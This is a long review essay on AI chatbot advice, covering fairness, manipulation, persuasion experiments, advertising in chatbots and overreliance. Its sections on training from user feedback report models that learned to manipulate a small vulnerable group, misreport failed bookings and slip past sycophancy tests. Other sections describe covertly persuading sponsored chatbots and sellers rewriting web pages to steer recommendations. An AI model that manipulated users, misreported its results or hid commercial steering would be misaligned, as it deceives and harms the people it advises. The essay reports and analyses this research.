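Giving people different advice is not always unfair. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, criticise earlier studies of film recommendations that counted any change as bias if it followed from a user mentioning her sex or age. They ask instead whether the new list suits her as well as the old one did. By this test, a woman may get quite different films and still be treated fairly, if both lists match her tastes equally well. A teenage girl may be treated unfairly even when her list changes little, if the films dropped are the ones she would have liked.

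This method requires a record of what the user likes. A film service has one, but a chatbot advising on a salary usually doesn't. It could instead rely on what the user has said and ask about the rest. Advice about flexible hours is relevant if the accounts clerk mentions that she collects her children at three o'clock, but it is a guess if the model bases it only on her name being Emily.

The guess may be accurate on average, since women may value flexibility more than men. Choukhmane points out, in Vereckey, that some differences in financial advice are desirable because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about her preferences is still discrimination. They add that the preferences partly reflect unequal conditions, so advice based on them can help preserve those conditions.

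Life expectancy is the harder case, because the clerk cannot tell the model how long she will live. The model can reasonably use an average if its answer states this, so that she can object if, for example, she is seriously ill. A lower salary target for women is much harder to defend as tailoring, since few people would prefer less pay for the same job. The model may be predicting what women currently earn, but a woman who asks for less because of that prediction will probably keep earning less.

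Differences that come from people's own wording call for another kind of criticism. A model that discusses debt with someone who asked about debt is answering her question, and she may be right to avoid stocks if she could not afford a loss. But a chatbot that responds identically to identical prompts can still give its best advice to people who already know what to ask. Blumberg reports that people with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation and got less personalised advice in return. A competent human adviser would have asked for the missing information.

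### The firms and authors left out

Advice also affects the companies whose products it recommends or leaves out. In the financial study, Vanguard investment products appeared in 6% of the models' replies and iShares products in 3.4%, though fewer than 0.4% of the prompts mentioned either company. Low-cost funds from such firms are a reasonable suggestion, but a smaller firm with an equally good fund may never be mentioned, and it cannot see why. In search results, it would at least have a ranking, perhaps a low one, that it could try to improve. De Silva told Blumberg that AI companies may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products, though the study found no evidence that anyone had paid for a mention.

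A provider can try to spread recommendations more widely, but *Understanding Biases in ChatGPT-based Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, 2024) found that telling the model to diversify its film recommendations made them up to 50% less accurate. Giving the model the standing role of a fair recommender worked better than adding a fairness instruction to the request. The provider controls such roles, so sellers and film-makers depend on a decision they have no say in.

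Authors can also lose recommendations to invented books, because each invented title takes the place of a real one. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, found that 7.4% of the books recommended by one system did not exist. That system used an old and fairly small language model, so current chatbots probably do better.

### When models learn from generated advice

Recommendations can influence the data from which the next system learns. Park and colleagues simulated this with recommender systems that contained language models. As a deliberate stress test, they assumed that users accepted every recommendation, although real people ignore many. They added those choices to the training data and retrained the systems over five periods. The recommendations became more concentrated on popular items. In one system, the distance between two groups of users in the software's internal map grew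 from 3.73 to 9.29, while a conventional recommender showed much weaker separation or none. Such a loop can therefore make items more alike while dividing users.

Chatbots could create a similar loop if people publish generated advice and providers train new models on it. Suppose 60% of human-written articles about investing recommend fund A and the rest recommend fund B. A model trained on them slightly exaggerates the majority view, multiplying the odds of A by 1.5, so it recommends A 69% of the time. If half of the next model's training text is human and half comes from the previous model, the next model recommends A 73% of the time. If each later model is trained on the same mix, the share settles at about 76%. If later models were trained only on the previous model's text, the share would keep rising towards 100% without any improvement in fund A.

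Real providers filter their training data, which could weaken the loop, or strengthen it if the filters favour familiar answers. Jiang and colleagues mention training on generated text as one possible reason why different companies' models resemble each other. They could not test this because the companies disclose too little about how they train their models.

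## When is generated advice manipulation?

Feedback between users and training can concentrate a model's recommendations, or give the model influence over a single user, without anyone planning it. This often makes it hard to say whether advice is manipulative or just bad. Philosophers who define manipulation agree about crude cases, such as lying to a frightened person to get her money, but they disagree about several things that chatbots can easily do.

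### Four ways to recommend a CV service

Suppose the accounts clerk asks a chatbot how to get a better job, and it recommends the £80 CV-writing service. It could have arrived at this recommendation in several ways:

- **A true argument that will work on her.** The chatbot's memory records that her younger sister recently got a promotion. Of several true points in the service's favour, the chatbot mentions that people in her sister's line of work often use it, because that one is most likely to move her.
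- **Flattery.** It tells her she is far too talented for her present job, then suggests the service.
- **An undisclosed sponsor.** The service pays the provider for each customer, and the chatbot doesn't mention this.
- **A model that has learned to please.** Nobody pays anybody. Users gave higher ratings to replies that offered an easy, encouraging next step than to replies that told them to rewrite the CV themselves, and training made such replies more common.

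Three of the accounts in the table are familiar. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning, as trickery, and, in Susser and colleagues' version, as covertly and intentionally exploiting someone's vulnerability. The last account comes from Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), which argues that manipulators are careless, in that they want to influence someone but do not care whether their method gives that person good reasons.

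| | Bypasses reasoning | Trickery | Covert, intentional exploitation | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True argument | Only if it works through envy | Only if it makes a minor point look important | Yes, if envy is a vulnerability and someone designed the selection | Yes, if "it will work" was the only test |
| Flattery | Yes, if the compliment does the persuading | Yes, if she hasn't earned it | Only if she misses its purpose and someone planned it | Usually |
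| Undisclosed sponsor | No | Yes | Yes, if her trust counts as a vulnerability | Yes, if the payment decided the advice |
| Learned to please | Often | Yes, if it leaves her with a false picture | No, unless the provider knew | Yes, if nobody checked |

Manipulation is hardest to identify when the argument is true, because good advisers also choose arguments to suit the listener. A doctor may tell a grandfather that giving up smoking will mean more years with his grandchildren, and tell a cyclist that it will improve her climbing. The doctor chooses arguments that are good reasons for each patient. A system that chooses whatever persuades doesn't check for this, but it may still produce the same sentence as the doctor, so nobody could tell the two apart from the transcript.

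Flattery is easier to notice, and people sometimes enjoy it without believing it. It may also change their minds less than one-sided facts do, as Rathje and colleagues found on political topics.

The case of the undisclosed sponsor is hard to explain if manipulation bypasses reasoning. The clerk reasons well from her belief that the chatbot chose this service for her sake. That belief is false, and she cannot allow for a payment she doesn't know about. The trickery account explains the case better, and it also explains why the provider wrongs her even if the service turns out to be excellent.

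### Whether somebody has to intend it

In the last of the four cases, perhaps no one meant to influence her. If so, she was not manipulated under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intent. There is good reason for that requirement, because "manipulation" is an accusation, and a sad film or a week of rain can also bypass a person's judgement without manipulating her.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that people look for when they call a system manipulative: an incentive to influence someone, intent, covertness and harm. Intent is the hardest of these to apply to software. One substitute is to ask whether the system would have behaved the same way if the behaviour had no effect on the user. A model that compliments users only because compliments raised its ratings would stop if they no longer did, and in that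 sense it produces the compliments for their effect.

That seems enough to separate a trained model from the weather, but who is to blame also depends heavily on what the provider knew. Instructing a model to exploit anxious users is worse than failing to test whether it does. The difference is small for the clerk, because the same sentence reaches her at the same moment and affects her in the same way. Klenk's account fits this division fairly well, since a company can be careless without having a plan.

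### Raising the score by changing the user

An optimiser that gets its reward from people's reactions can raise its score by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

Suppose the clerk will have two conversations with a chatbot that gets one point each time she gives a reply a thumbs-up. She is steady now and slightly prefers frank replies, but she could come to rely on reassurance. The table gives invented probabilities that she approves of each kind of reply.

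| Her state | Frank reply | Reassuring reply |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliant on reassurance | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A frank reply leaves her steady. A reassuring reply in the first conversation has an 80% chance of making her reliant by the second. A system that looks only at the present conversation gives the frank reply, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and does the same next time. A system that adds up both conversations compares

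frank first: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20

reassuring first: 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 1.34

The strategy gives up a tenth of a point now to make the user easier to please later. Her ratings rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.84. But if the steady clerk could judge both conversations by her own standards, she would approve of a reassuring reply only half the time, and the total would be 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 1.02. The strategy therefore beats the alternative when judged by her later tastes, but does worse when judged by her present ones.

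Trying to change her is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than one in three, because the attempt loses 0.1 and success later gains 0.3. If she comes back ten more times and the change lasts, the required chance falls to one in thirty. Long relationships therefore make even an unreliable method of changing someone worthwhile.

Computer scientists first worked this out for recommender systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that building systems to consider only the immediate reward can fail to prevent the problem. They gave learning programs a simple game in which accepting a smaller reward in one round increased the reward in the next. Programs designed to ignore future rewards sometimes learned to accept the smaller reward when an outer process selected among them by their performance over time. Companies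 run this kind of process when they try several versions of a product and keep the one with the best results after a month. Krueger and colleagues suggested moving the programs between groups of users, so that no program benefits from the changes it has caused.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simple system on simulated readers whose political tastes shifted with what they read. The system learned to polarise readers with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that catered to their polarised tastes succeeded more reliably. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour "user tampering".

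*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, then penalising changes that differ from those that seem safe, such as the changes that would have happened without the recommender. In simulations, this reduced unwanted shifts while the recommendations stayed engaging.

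All three studies used artificial users or environments, and the researchers decided how easily these would change. The results show that a system will exploit a user's changeability if it exists, but they provide little evidence of how changeable real people are. The small effects in the trials of social media feeds suggest that real people are less changeable than the simulated users.

The remedy also fits advice less well than news, because people who ask for advice are often asking to have their minds changed. If a good conversation makes the clerk realise that she cares more about free evenings than about a title, a penalty on all preference shifts would discourage that conversation. Somebody has to decide which shifts are improvements, and a clerk's later approval is poor evidence that hers was one, because the reliant clerk in the example also approves.

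### Models trained on simulated users' feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the same worry on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained small open models on conversations that simulated users, played by other language models, had rated well. The settings included a therapy-like chat, a booking assistant and requests for advice. The models learned to encourage harmful habits that a user wanted to hear defended, and to misreport failed bookings, because users who believed a booking had worked gave better ratings.

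In one version, only 2% of users would reward such behaviour. The models learned to recognise these few and manipulate them, and behaved normally with everyone else. Training on approval can therefore produce faults that most users never meet. A shared model can learn to treat one kind of person differently, and a tester who is not that kind of person will see nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected little. Adding safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases, but in others the models moved to subtler forms of the same behaviour.

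These were 2024 models, far weaker than current ones, and simulated users may be easier to fool than people. An update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 partly confirmed the finding outside the laboratory, but that model flattered people in general, and the episode gave no evidence that it had learned to pick out vulnerable users.

### How persuasive conversation is

A model that learns to exploit people must also be able to influence them. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, review experiments made public up to October 2025 and find that language models often persuade about as well as people do, and sometimes better. In one large study, a single message written by a model shifted attitudes to a policy by about six percentage points. In another, across three countries, three rounds of dialogue with a model shifted voters' preferences, and part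 of the effect lasted more than a month.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A conversation shifted people's agreement roughly 40 to 50% more than a written message from the same model, a difference of about three percentage points. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalisation added less than half a percentage point on average. The most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

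Two other studies had suggested that personalisation matters more. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write short messages, such as advertisements and climate appeals, to suit particular personalities or political and moral outlooks. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were more influential than untailored ones. The studies mainly measured people's own judgements of a message, and a reader can find an advertisement appealing without changing her mind or buying anything.

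In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political allegiance. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. If a human succeeded with 30% of people, for example, GPT-4 would succeed with about 44%. Without the facts, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not detectably differ from a human's.

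The three results conflict less than their summaries suggest. The debate study's main result compares a personalised model with a person, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised and unpersonalised models, which isolates the effect of personalisation. They also had far more participants, so they could measure a small effect precisely. Noels and colleagues also report mixed findings on targeted political messages. The best current estimate is that knowing a few facts about someone helps a persuader only slightly, at least on politics. None of these experiments gave the model the kind of information a chatbot with memory may have after a year, such as what the clerk says when she is frightened.

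In these experiments, researchers told the model which way to push, and the participants had not come for help with a decision. Chatbots normally give advice without such instructions, and ordinary chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved people towards the middle. The experiments therefore measure what a chatbot could do if its provider, or a customer of its provider, gave it a side to take. That might be easier in one respect when people want advice, because they start the conversation themselves. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that the main obstacle to political persuasion by chatbot is the cost of getting voters to talk to one.

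### Advertising and shopping in late 2026

Sellers have an obvious interest in getting chatbots to favor their products. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, gave totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

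OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for advertisements. Adults on the Free and Go plans see labelled advertisements, separate from the reply. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. Users can turn off personalisation, and Free users can opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. Above all, OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning advertisements do not influence what ChatGPT writes. The engineering seems to support this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system for choosing advertisements, in which another language model reads the chat and suggests candidates.

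Accounts differ on what that system uses. OpenAI's page lists the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to advertisements, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the system uses the current conversation and leaves out past chats and memories. The clerk would have reason to care about the difference, because an advertisement for a CV service under a question about CVs is much like one in a newspaper's jobs section, while one based on what she said about burnout in March is closer to Susser and colleagues' example of the psychiatrist's advertisement.

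Google has gone further towards mixing advertisements with advice. Its AI Mode answers searches in prose. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests in which a labelled advertisement can appear in AI Mode's own list of recommendations, for instance among the best language apps for a trip. The advertisement also includes an explanation of the product written by Google's Gemini model, and Google calls this explanation "independent". Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that in October Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Google says AI Mode searches are on average three times as long as ordinary ones, so people give it more information to match advertisements against.

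*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects the other companies' official positions as of May 2026.

| Product | Commercial content | The provider's stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Advertisements below the reply on two plans | They do not influence answers |
| Google AI Mode | Advertisements beside recommendations and, in tests, among them | A "Sponsored" label |
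| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the reply, with a line linking them to the conversation | Separate from the reply |
| Meta AI | Product suggestions; chats may affect advertisements on Meta's other platforms | Meta discloses no paid placement in the chat |
| Perplexity | Product cards and purchases inside the chat | Sellers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No advertisements or unrequested product placements |

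Anthropic still had no plan to sell advertising when it filed to go public in October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In *Claude is a space to think*, the company objects even to advertisements kept out of the reply, because they give a provider a reason to maximise how long and how often people use the chatbot. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in this argument, but it is sound as far as it goes. Keeping advertisements separate from answers stops a seller from buying the sentence about the CV service, but it doesn't address the two-conversation problem, in which the provider benefits simply because the clerk comes back.

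Anthropic also predicts that advertising tends to spread once a company starts it. Changes to OpenAI's rules give this prediction some early support. In February the rules kept advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance advertisements, and had changed its rules four times since March. These advertisements are still very different from paid advice, and a regulated pension firm may be a better advertiser than an unregulated one.

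### Whether people notice a sponsor

Promises of separation matter because a model that takes a sponsor's side can be very effective. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading models, which either placed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally or tried to persuade people to choose them. One persuasive version carried a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another had instructions to hide what it was doing.

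| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

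Conversation alone made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did not sell detectably more than the search page. This is mildly reassuring about advertisements below a reply. The instruction to persuade is what increased sales, and all five models, including a Claude model, followed it about equally well. A provider's refusal to carry advertising therefore doesn't prevent another company from using its model to build a chatbot that persuades people to buy.

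The models rarely made false claims. They were most persuasive when they made the alternatives look worse, by attaching caveats to the other books or describing them briefly and blandly. A recommendation can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, which is how the true argument in the clerk's case becomes trickery. She could check everything the chatbot wrote about the CV service, find no errors, and still not learn that a library's free help deserved more than the half line it got.

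Labels reduced the share who took a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. On the trickery account, the label should have ended most of the manipulation, because people then knew about the sponsor, but it changed little on the account that defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The participants' later behaviour somewhat favours the second account. When the researchers explained the experiment afterwards and again let people swap their book for a dollar, the share keeping the book fell by about five points, whether or not people had seen the labels. It seems people learned from the label who was paying, but not how the model was influencing them. The current product most like this version is Google's labelled advertisements with explanations by Gemini, though Google describes the explanations as independent, while the experiment's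 model was instructed to sell.

It is harder to say how much anyone lost. Before the explanation, people kept their book at similar rates in every version, and most who kept it then also kept it afterwards. If manipulation requires harm, this might not count. But one e-book is much like another to somebody browsing, and the sponsored ones were no worse than the rest because the researchers picked them at random. With a product such as a pension, the sponsored option could be worse than the others.

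Users who suspect steering have at least one defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which most models recommended a more expensive, sponsored flight when the company deploying them nudged them towards it. A short request for a comparison table stopped twelve models from recommending the sponsored flight. A table gives every option the same columns, which makes it harder to pass over a rival in a few words. But users have to think to ask for one, and most people in the book experiment did not suspect they were being steered.

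Qiu and Mei offer a general measure of this kind of influence. For a product x, a user u and a context c, it is

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that the chatbot recommends the product, or the user selects it, when a commercial instruction π is in force, and the second is the same probability without the instruction. If a chatbot would recommend the CV service to 20 in 100 people like the clerk without a deal and to 60 with one, the deal's influence is 40 percentage points. This influence can be calculated without a theory of anyone's intentions. However, usually only the provider can run the chatbot with and without the instruction, and the measure is hard to apply when the instruction changes how the chatbot frames a choice, what the user does next or, over months, what she wants. Qiu and Mei find that companies and researchers have concentrated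 on the form of influence that is easiest to detect, the mention of a product.

### Outsiders who write for the model

A chatbot can also favour a product when the chatbot's provider has taken no money. Many chatbots read web pages before they answer, so sellers have begun to rewrite their pages to win recommendations. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 600 shopping questions in *SafeGEO* and found that rewritten pages could get a flawed product recommended far more often, even when it lacked something the user had said she needed. Simple defences, such as making the model check important claims against other sources before ranking the products, removed only part of the effect.

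In these cases the manipulator is the seller, who deceives the clerk through a chatbot that has no stake in the result. What she sees looks the same as it would with a paid placement, and a "Sponsored" label could not help, because the provider doesn't know that it is passing on an advertisement. Qiu and Mei therefore separate the remedies: disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for a platform that favours its own products, and security work for outside interference. Some of this security work has started. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that in November 2026 Anthropic banned the use of Claude to build networks of fake sites meant to sway AI answers. The ban applies only to Claude, so sellers can still build the same sites with another model.

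## Does taking advice from a chatbot weaken people's own judgement?

Advice that is accurate, unsponsored and free of flattery can still do harm if the people who rely on it become worse at deciding for themselves. Critics call this a loss of autonomy, or overreliance, which means following or depending on a system more than its quality, or the user's own interest, justifies. Both terms cover several problems, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one problem for evidence of another.

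Suppose a chatbot tells an accounts clerk to wait until June before she resigns, and she waits. This shows only that she followed the advice, and she may have done so without considering whether the chatbot's reasons were good. If she takes all such questions to a chatbot for two years, she may also become less able to answer them alone and may stop talking to the colleague and the union representative she used to ask.

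| Possible effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| She follows the advice | People who get the advice act differently from similar people who don't |
| She follows it without scrutiny | People follow it just as readily when the reasons are poor |
| She loses the ability to decide | After long use, people decide worse when the chatbot is not there |
| She turns away from human advisers | People who use a chatbot consult friends and experts less than similar people without one |

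Each of these can happen without the others. Someone may check all of a chatbot's advice and still follow it every time because it is sound. A person can also accept every answer uncritically without seeing her friends any less often.

### Relying on advice by choice

A person can follow advice without becoming less autonomous. If an autonomous decision is one that the person would endorse on reflection, a clerk acts autonomously when she concludes that her union representative understands notice periods better than she does and follows his advice. She chose the adviser and could have ignored him. People also hand over decisions they care little about so they can give more attention to the ones that matter to them.

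*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are false, her value judgements are not really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. The definition doesn't include deferring to someone, as children do with their parents and adults sometimes do when they choose to let another person lead. It also doesn't include losing a skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where she wants to go.

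By this test, the clerk loses little if she forgets how to work out a notice period, but she still needs to be able to tell what she wants from a job so that she can notice when advice doesn't suit her.

The definition depends only on outcomes. If a chatbot always recommended what the clerk values, she would count as fully empowered even if she could no longer decide what to eat without it. Anyone who thinks of autonomy as competence would say that she had lost an important ability and was lucky that the recommendations matched her values. The definition also works best for people who already know their values. Many people ask for advice because they don't yet know what they want, and then it is hard to say whether a chatbot has distorted their values or helped to form them.

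### How many people do what the chatbot says

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people act on a chatbot's advice. The study came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, the researchers had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model was told to be especially careful, whether it was told to suggest concrete steps, and whether it received the person's questionnaire answers. A ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies.

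Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Among those who had discussed a problem, the figure was 77.7% if the model had their personal details and 73.6% if it did not. The true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 8 percentage points.

The hobby figure is surprisingly high, partly because chatbots give advice whatever the subject. The one in the control group made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and a suggestion to try a new recipe is easy to act on. Some participants may also have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it, or because they misremembered. The same errors would affect the 75.6% figure, and subtracting one figure from the other does not reliably remove them because the two groups received advice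 about different things.

Even if people report honestly whether they followed a chatbot's advice, we can't tell from their answers how much the advice changed what they did. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people to update their CVs, and three weeks later 75 of them have done so. If 60 would have done it anyway, the advice changed what 15 of them did. To measure this, researchers would need a group with the same problems who received no advice and reported whether they had taken the same steps. Luettgau and colleagues had no such group. They did find that people were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't just telling people to do what they already planned. But this is a correlation, and people may remember surprising advice better.

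The researchers were most concerned that people did not seem to become more careful as the stakes rose. A language model rated the stakes of each conversation's main piece of advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people reported following the advice even when the stakes were rated high. The best estimate was that people followed high-stakes advice slightly less often, but the data were also consistent with no difference.

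That is weak evidence of overreliance, because some high-stakes advice is good. A person with worrying symptoms should follow advice to see a doctor, especially if the symptoms are serious. The advice in this trial was also unusually safe. The researchers had trained a filter, with help from clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. A later check found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the model's messages. Luettgau and colleagues could therefore measure how often people follow mostly sensible advice, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice.

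Following the advice did not leave people better off than chatting about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, people who discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up the two groups scored the same. Personal details made the advice a little better for well-being, but only enough to match the hobby group. In every group, about 6 to 8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the advice did not seem to harm a minority either. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about how either kind of conversation compares with having none. Three weeks is also a short time for career advice to show benefits.

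### Whether people weigh the reasons

Advice can change a person's mind through deference or through persuasion by reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) illustrate the difference in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Most people who hear from a physicist that matter has more than four phases defer, believing it because the physicist said so. Someone whose friend says that a mountain bike is a bad choice for a flat, paved ride to work can be persuaded by reasons, because she can see the point for herself.

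To separate the two, Landes and colleagues gave 663 British participants everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. They then tried out an AI adviser by asking it their own questions, which it answered sensibly, and finally read its recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got sensible reasons for the recommendation, such as what the extra money could pay for. Another got no reasons, only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma. The last group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

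In the first two groups together, answers moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option, with no detectable difference between people who had read reasons and people who had not. Among those who read about sentient laptops, answers moved 6.9 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and accept it if nothing looks wrong.

This may overstate how much people defer. Anyone who reads the dilemma can see the argument for taking the extra $100, and the version without reasons mentioned both prices, so some participants may have supplied the missing reason themselves. The group without reasons moved by 6.9 points, which implies a shift of roughly 10 in the group with sensible ones. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference that small between the groups. Nothing depended on the answers either, and people might read more carefully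 if the decision involved their own uncle.

Two earlier experiments in the same paper are harder to explain away. In one, 490 people first asked the adviser for help with problems of their own. For half of them, the researchers had told it to give useless advice, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. People rated this adviser far worse than the good one, but when it later gave sensible advice on a dilemma, it influenced them about as much. In the other experiment, 189 people read advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. They considered the philosopher more reliable, but the label made no detectable difference to their answers.

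*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found the same gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, yet still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules rather than to the best overall consequences. Surveys in which people say they distrust chatbots are therefore weak evidence that chatbots don't influence them.

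Accepting any chatbot answer that seems good enough can be a reasonable policy. Suppose a chatbot is right on 75 questions out of 100, and a clerk working alone would be right on 60. When she rejects the chatbot's answer, she decides for herself and is right 60% of the time.

| How she reads the advice | Wrong answers she rejects | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 25 | 75 |
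| Rejects obvious nonsense | 5 of 25 | 78 |
| Examines the reasons | 15 of 25 | 84 |

For notice periods, even accepting every answer is better than deciding alone. Screening out nonsense helps a little and examining the reasons helps more, although a sceptic who also rejected ten of the right answers would be right only 80 times. But if the question is whether she would be happier in another job, she has years of evidence that the chatbot lacks, and might be right 80 times out of 100 without help. She would then make five fewer good decisions by accepting everything, and even if she screened out nonsense she would be right only 79 times. Accepting everything would therefore be overreliance on this question, even though it helps her with notice periods.

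The figures also depend on the assumptions that each question has a right answer and that only the answer matters. Landes and colleagues agree with Hills that, for moral questions, people should also want to understand the reasons. Someone who apologises to her uncle because a chatbot told her to may be doing the right thing without understanding why it is right, and will need to ask again next time.

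### Asking for the answer itself

Asking a chatbot for a verdict, or "oracle use", might seem the clearest sign that people are giving up their own judgement. Cheng and colleagues divide such requests into four tasks and pair two roles for the chatbot, supplying the answer and helping the user find it.

| Task | The chatbot as oracle | The chatbot as helper |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this email mean my manager wants me gone?" | Contextualizer: "What are some ways to read this email?" |
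| Judging conduct | Evaluator: "Was I wrong to snap at him?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see this quarrel?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I quit?" | Strategist: "What could I do besides quitting?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write my sister an apology" | Editor: "Make my apology to my sister warmer" |

A language model assigned each message one of these roles or none. Its label matched a human annotator's a little over 70% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other about as well, so the categories are hard to tell apart.

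In the chat histories that 52 Americans donated, oracle requests grew as a share of personal questions but not of all messages. Within that flat total, the odds that a message asked for ghost-writing fell by nearly half each year, while the odds that a message was an oracle request, with the writing roles excluded, rose by about 30% a year. Among personal questions, requests for an interpretation grew fastest, those for a decision grew more slowly, and those for a range of options declined. But a larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, showed no significant change in the overall oracle share.

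The form of a request does not show what the person did with the answer. The clerk may type "should I quit?" because it is quicker than writing a careful question, then read the reply and disagree with it. She may also ask for five options and take the first. An oracle can also help people understand themselves. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip revealed what they had wanted all along. If the chatbot tells the clerk to quit and she feels disappointed, she has learned that she may want to stay. Cheng and colleagues think this happens less with chatbots than with coins, because a chatbot gives a specific, confident answer with reasons, often in the direction the person already leans.

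People seem to treat chatbots differently from how they treat other people. Cheng and colleagues asked 520 people to discuss a decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled as either an AI or another participant. The partner was always a language model. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the "AI" and 11.1% of messages to the "person". The model also wrote differently when it played a person, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

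The donors' reactions are better evidence on autonomy than their requests, because the reactions show whether people endorse their own habits. Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked the roles they used chatbots for, and only 12 of 52 identified their most frequent one. They ranked an oracle role low or left it out in 49% of the cases where it was among their three most common, compared with 19% for the helping roles. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how they use advice.

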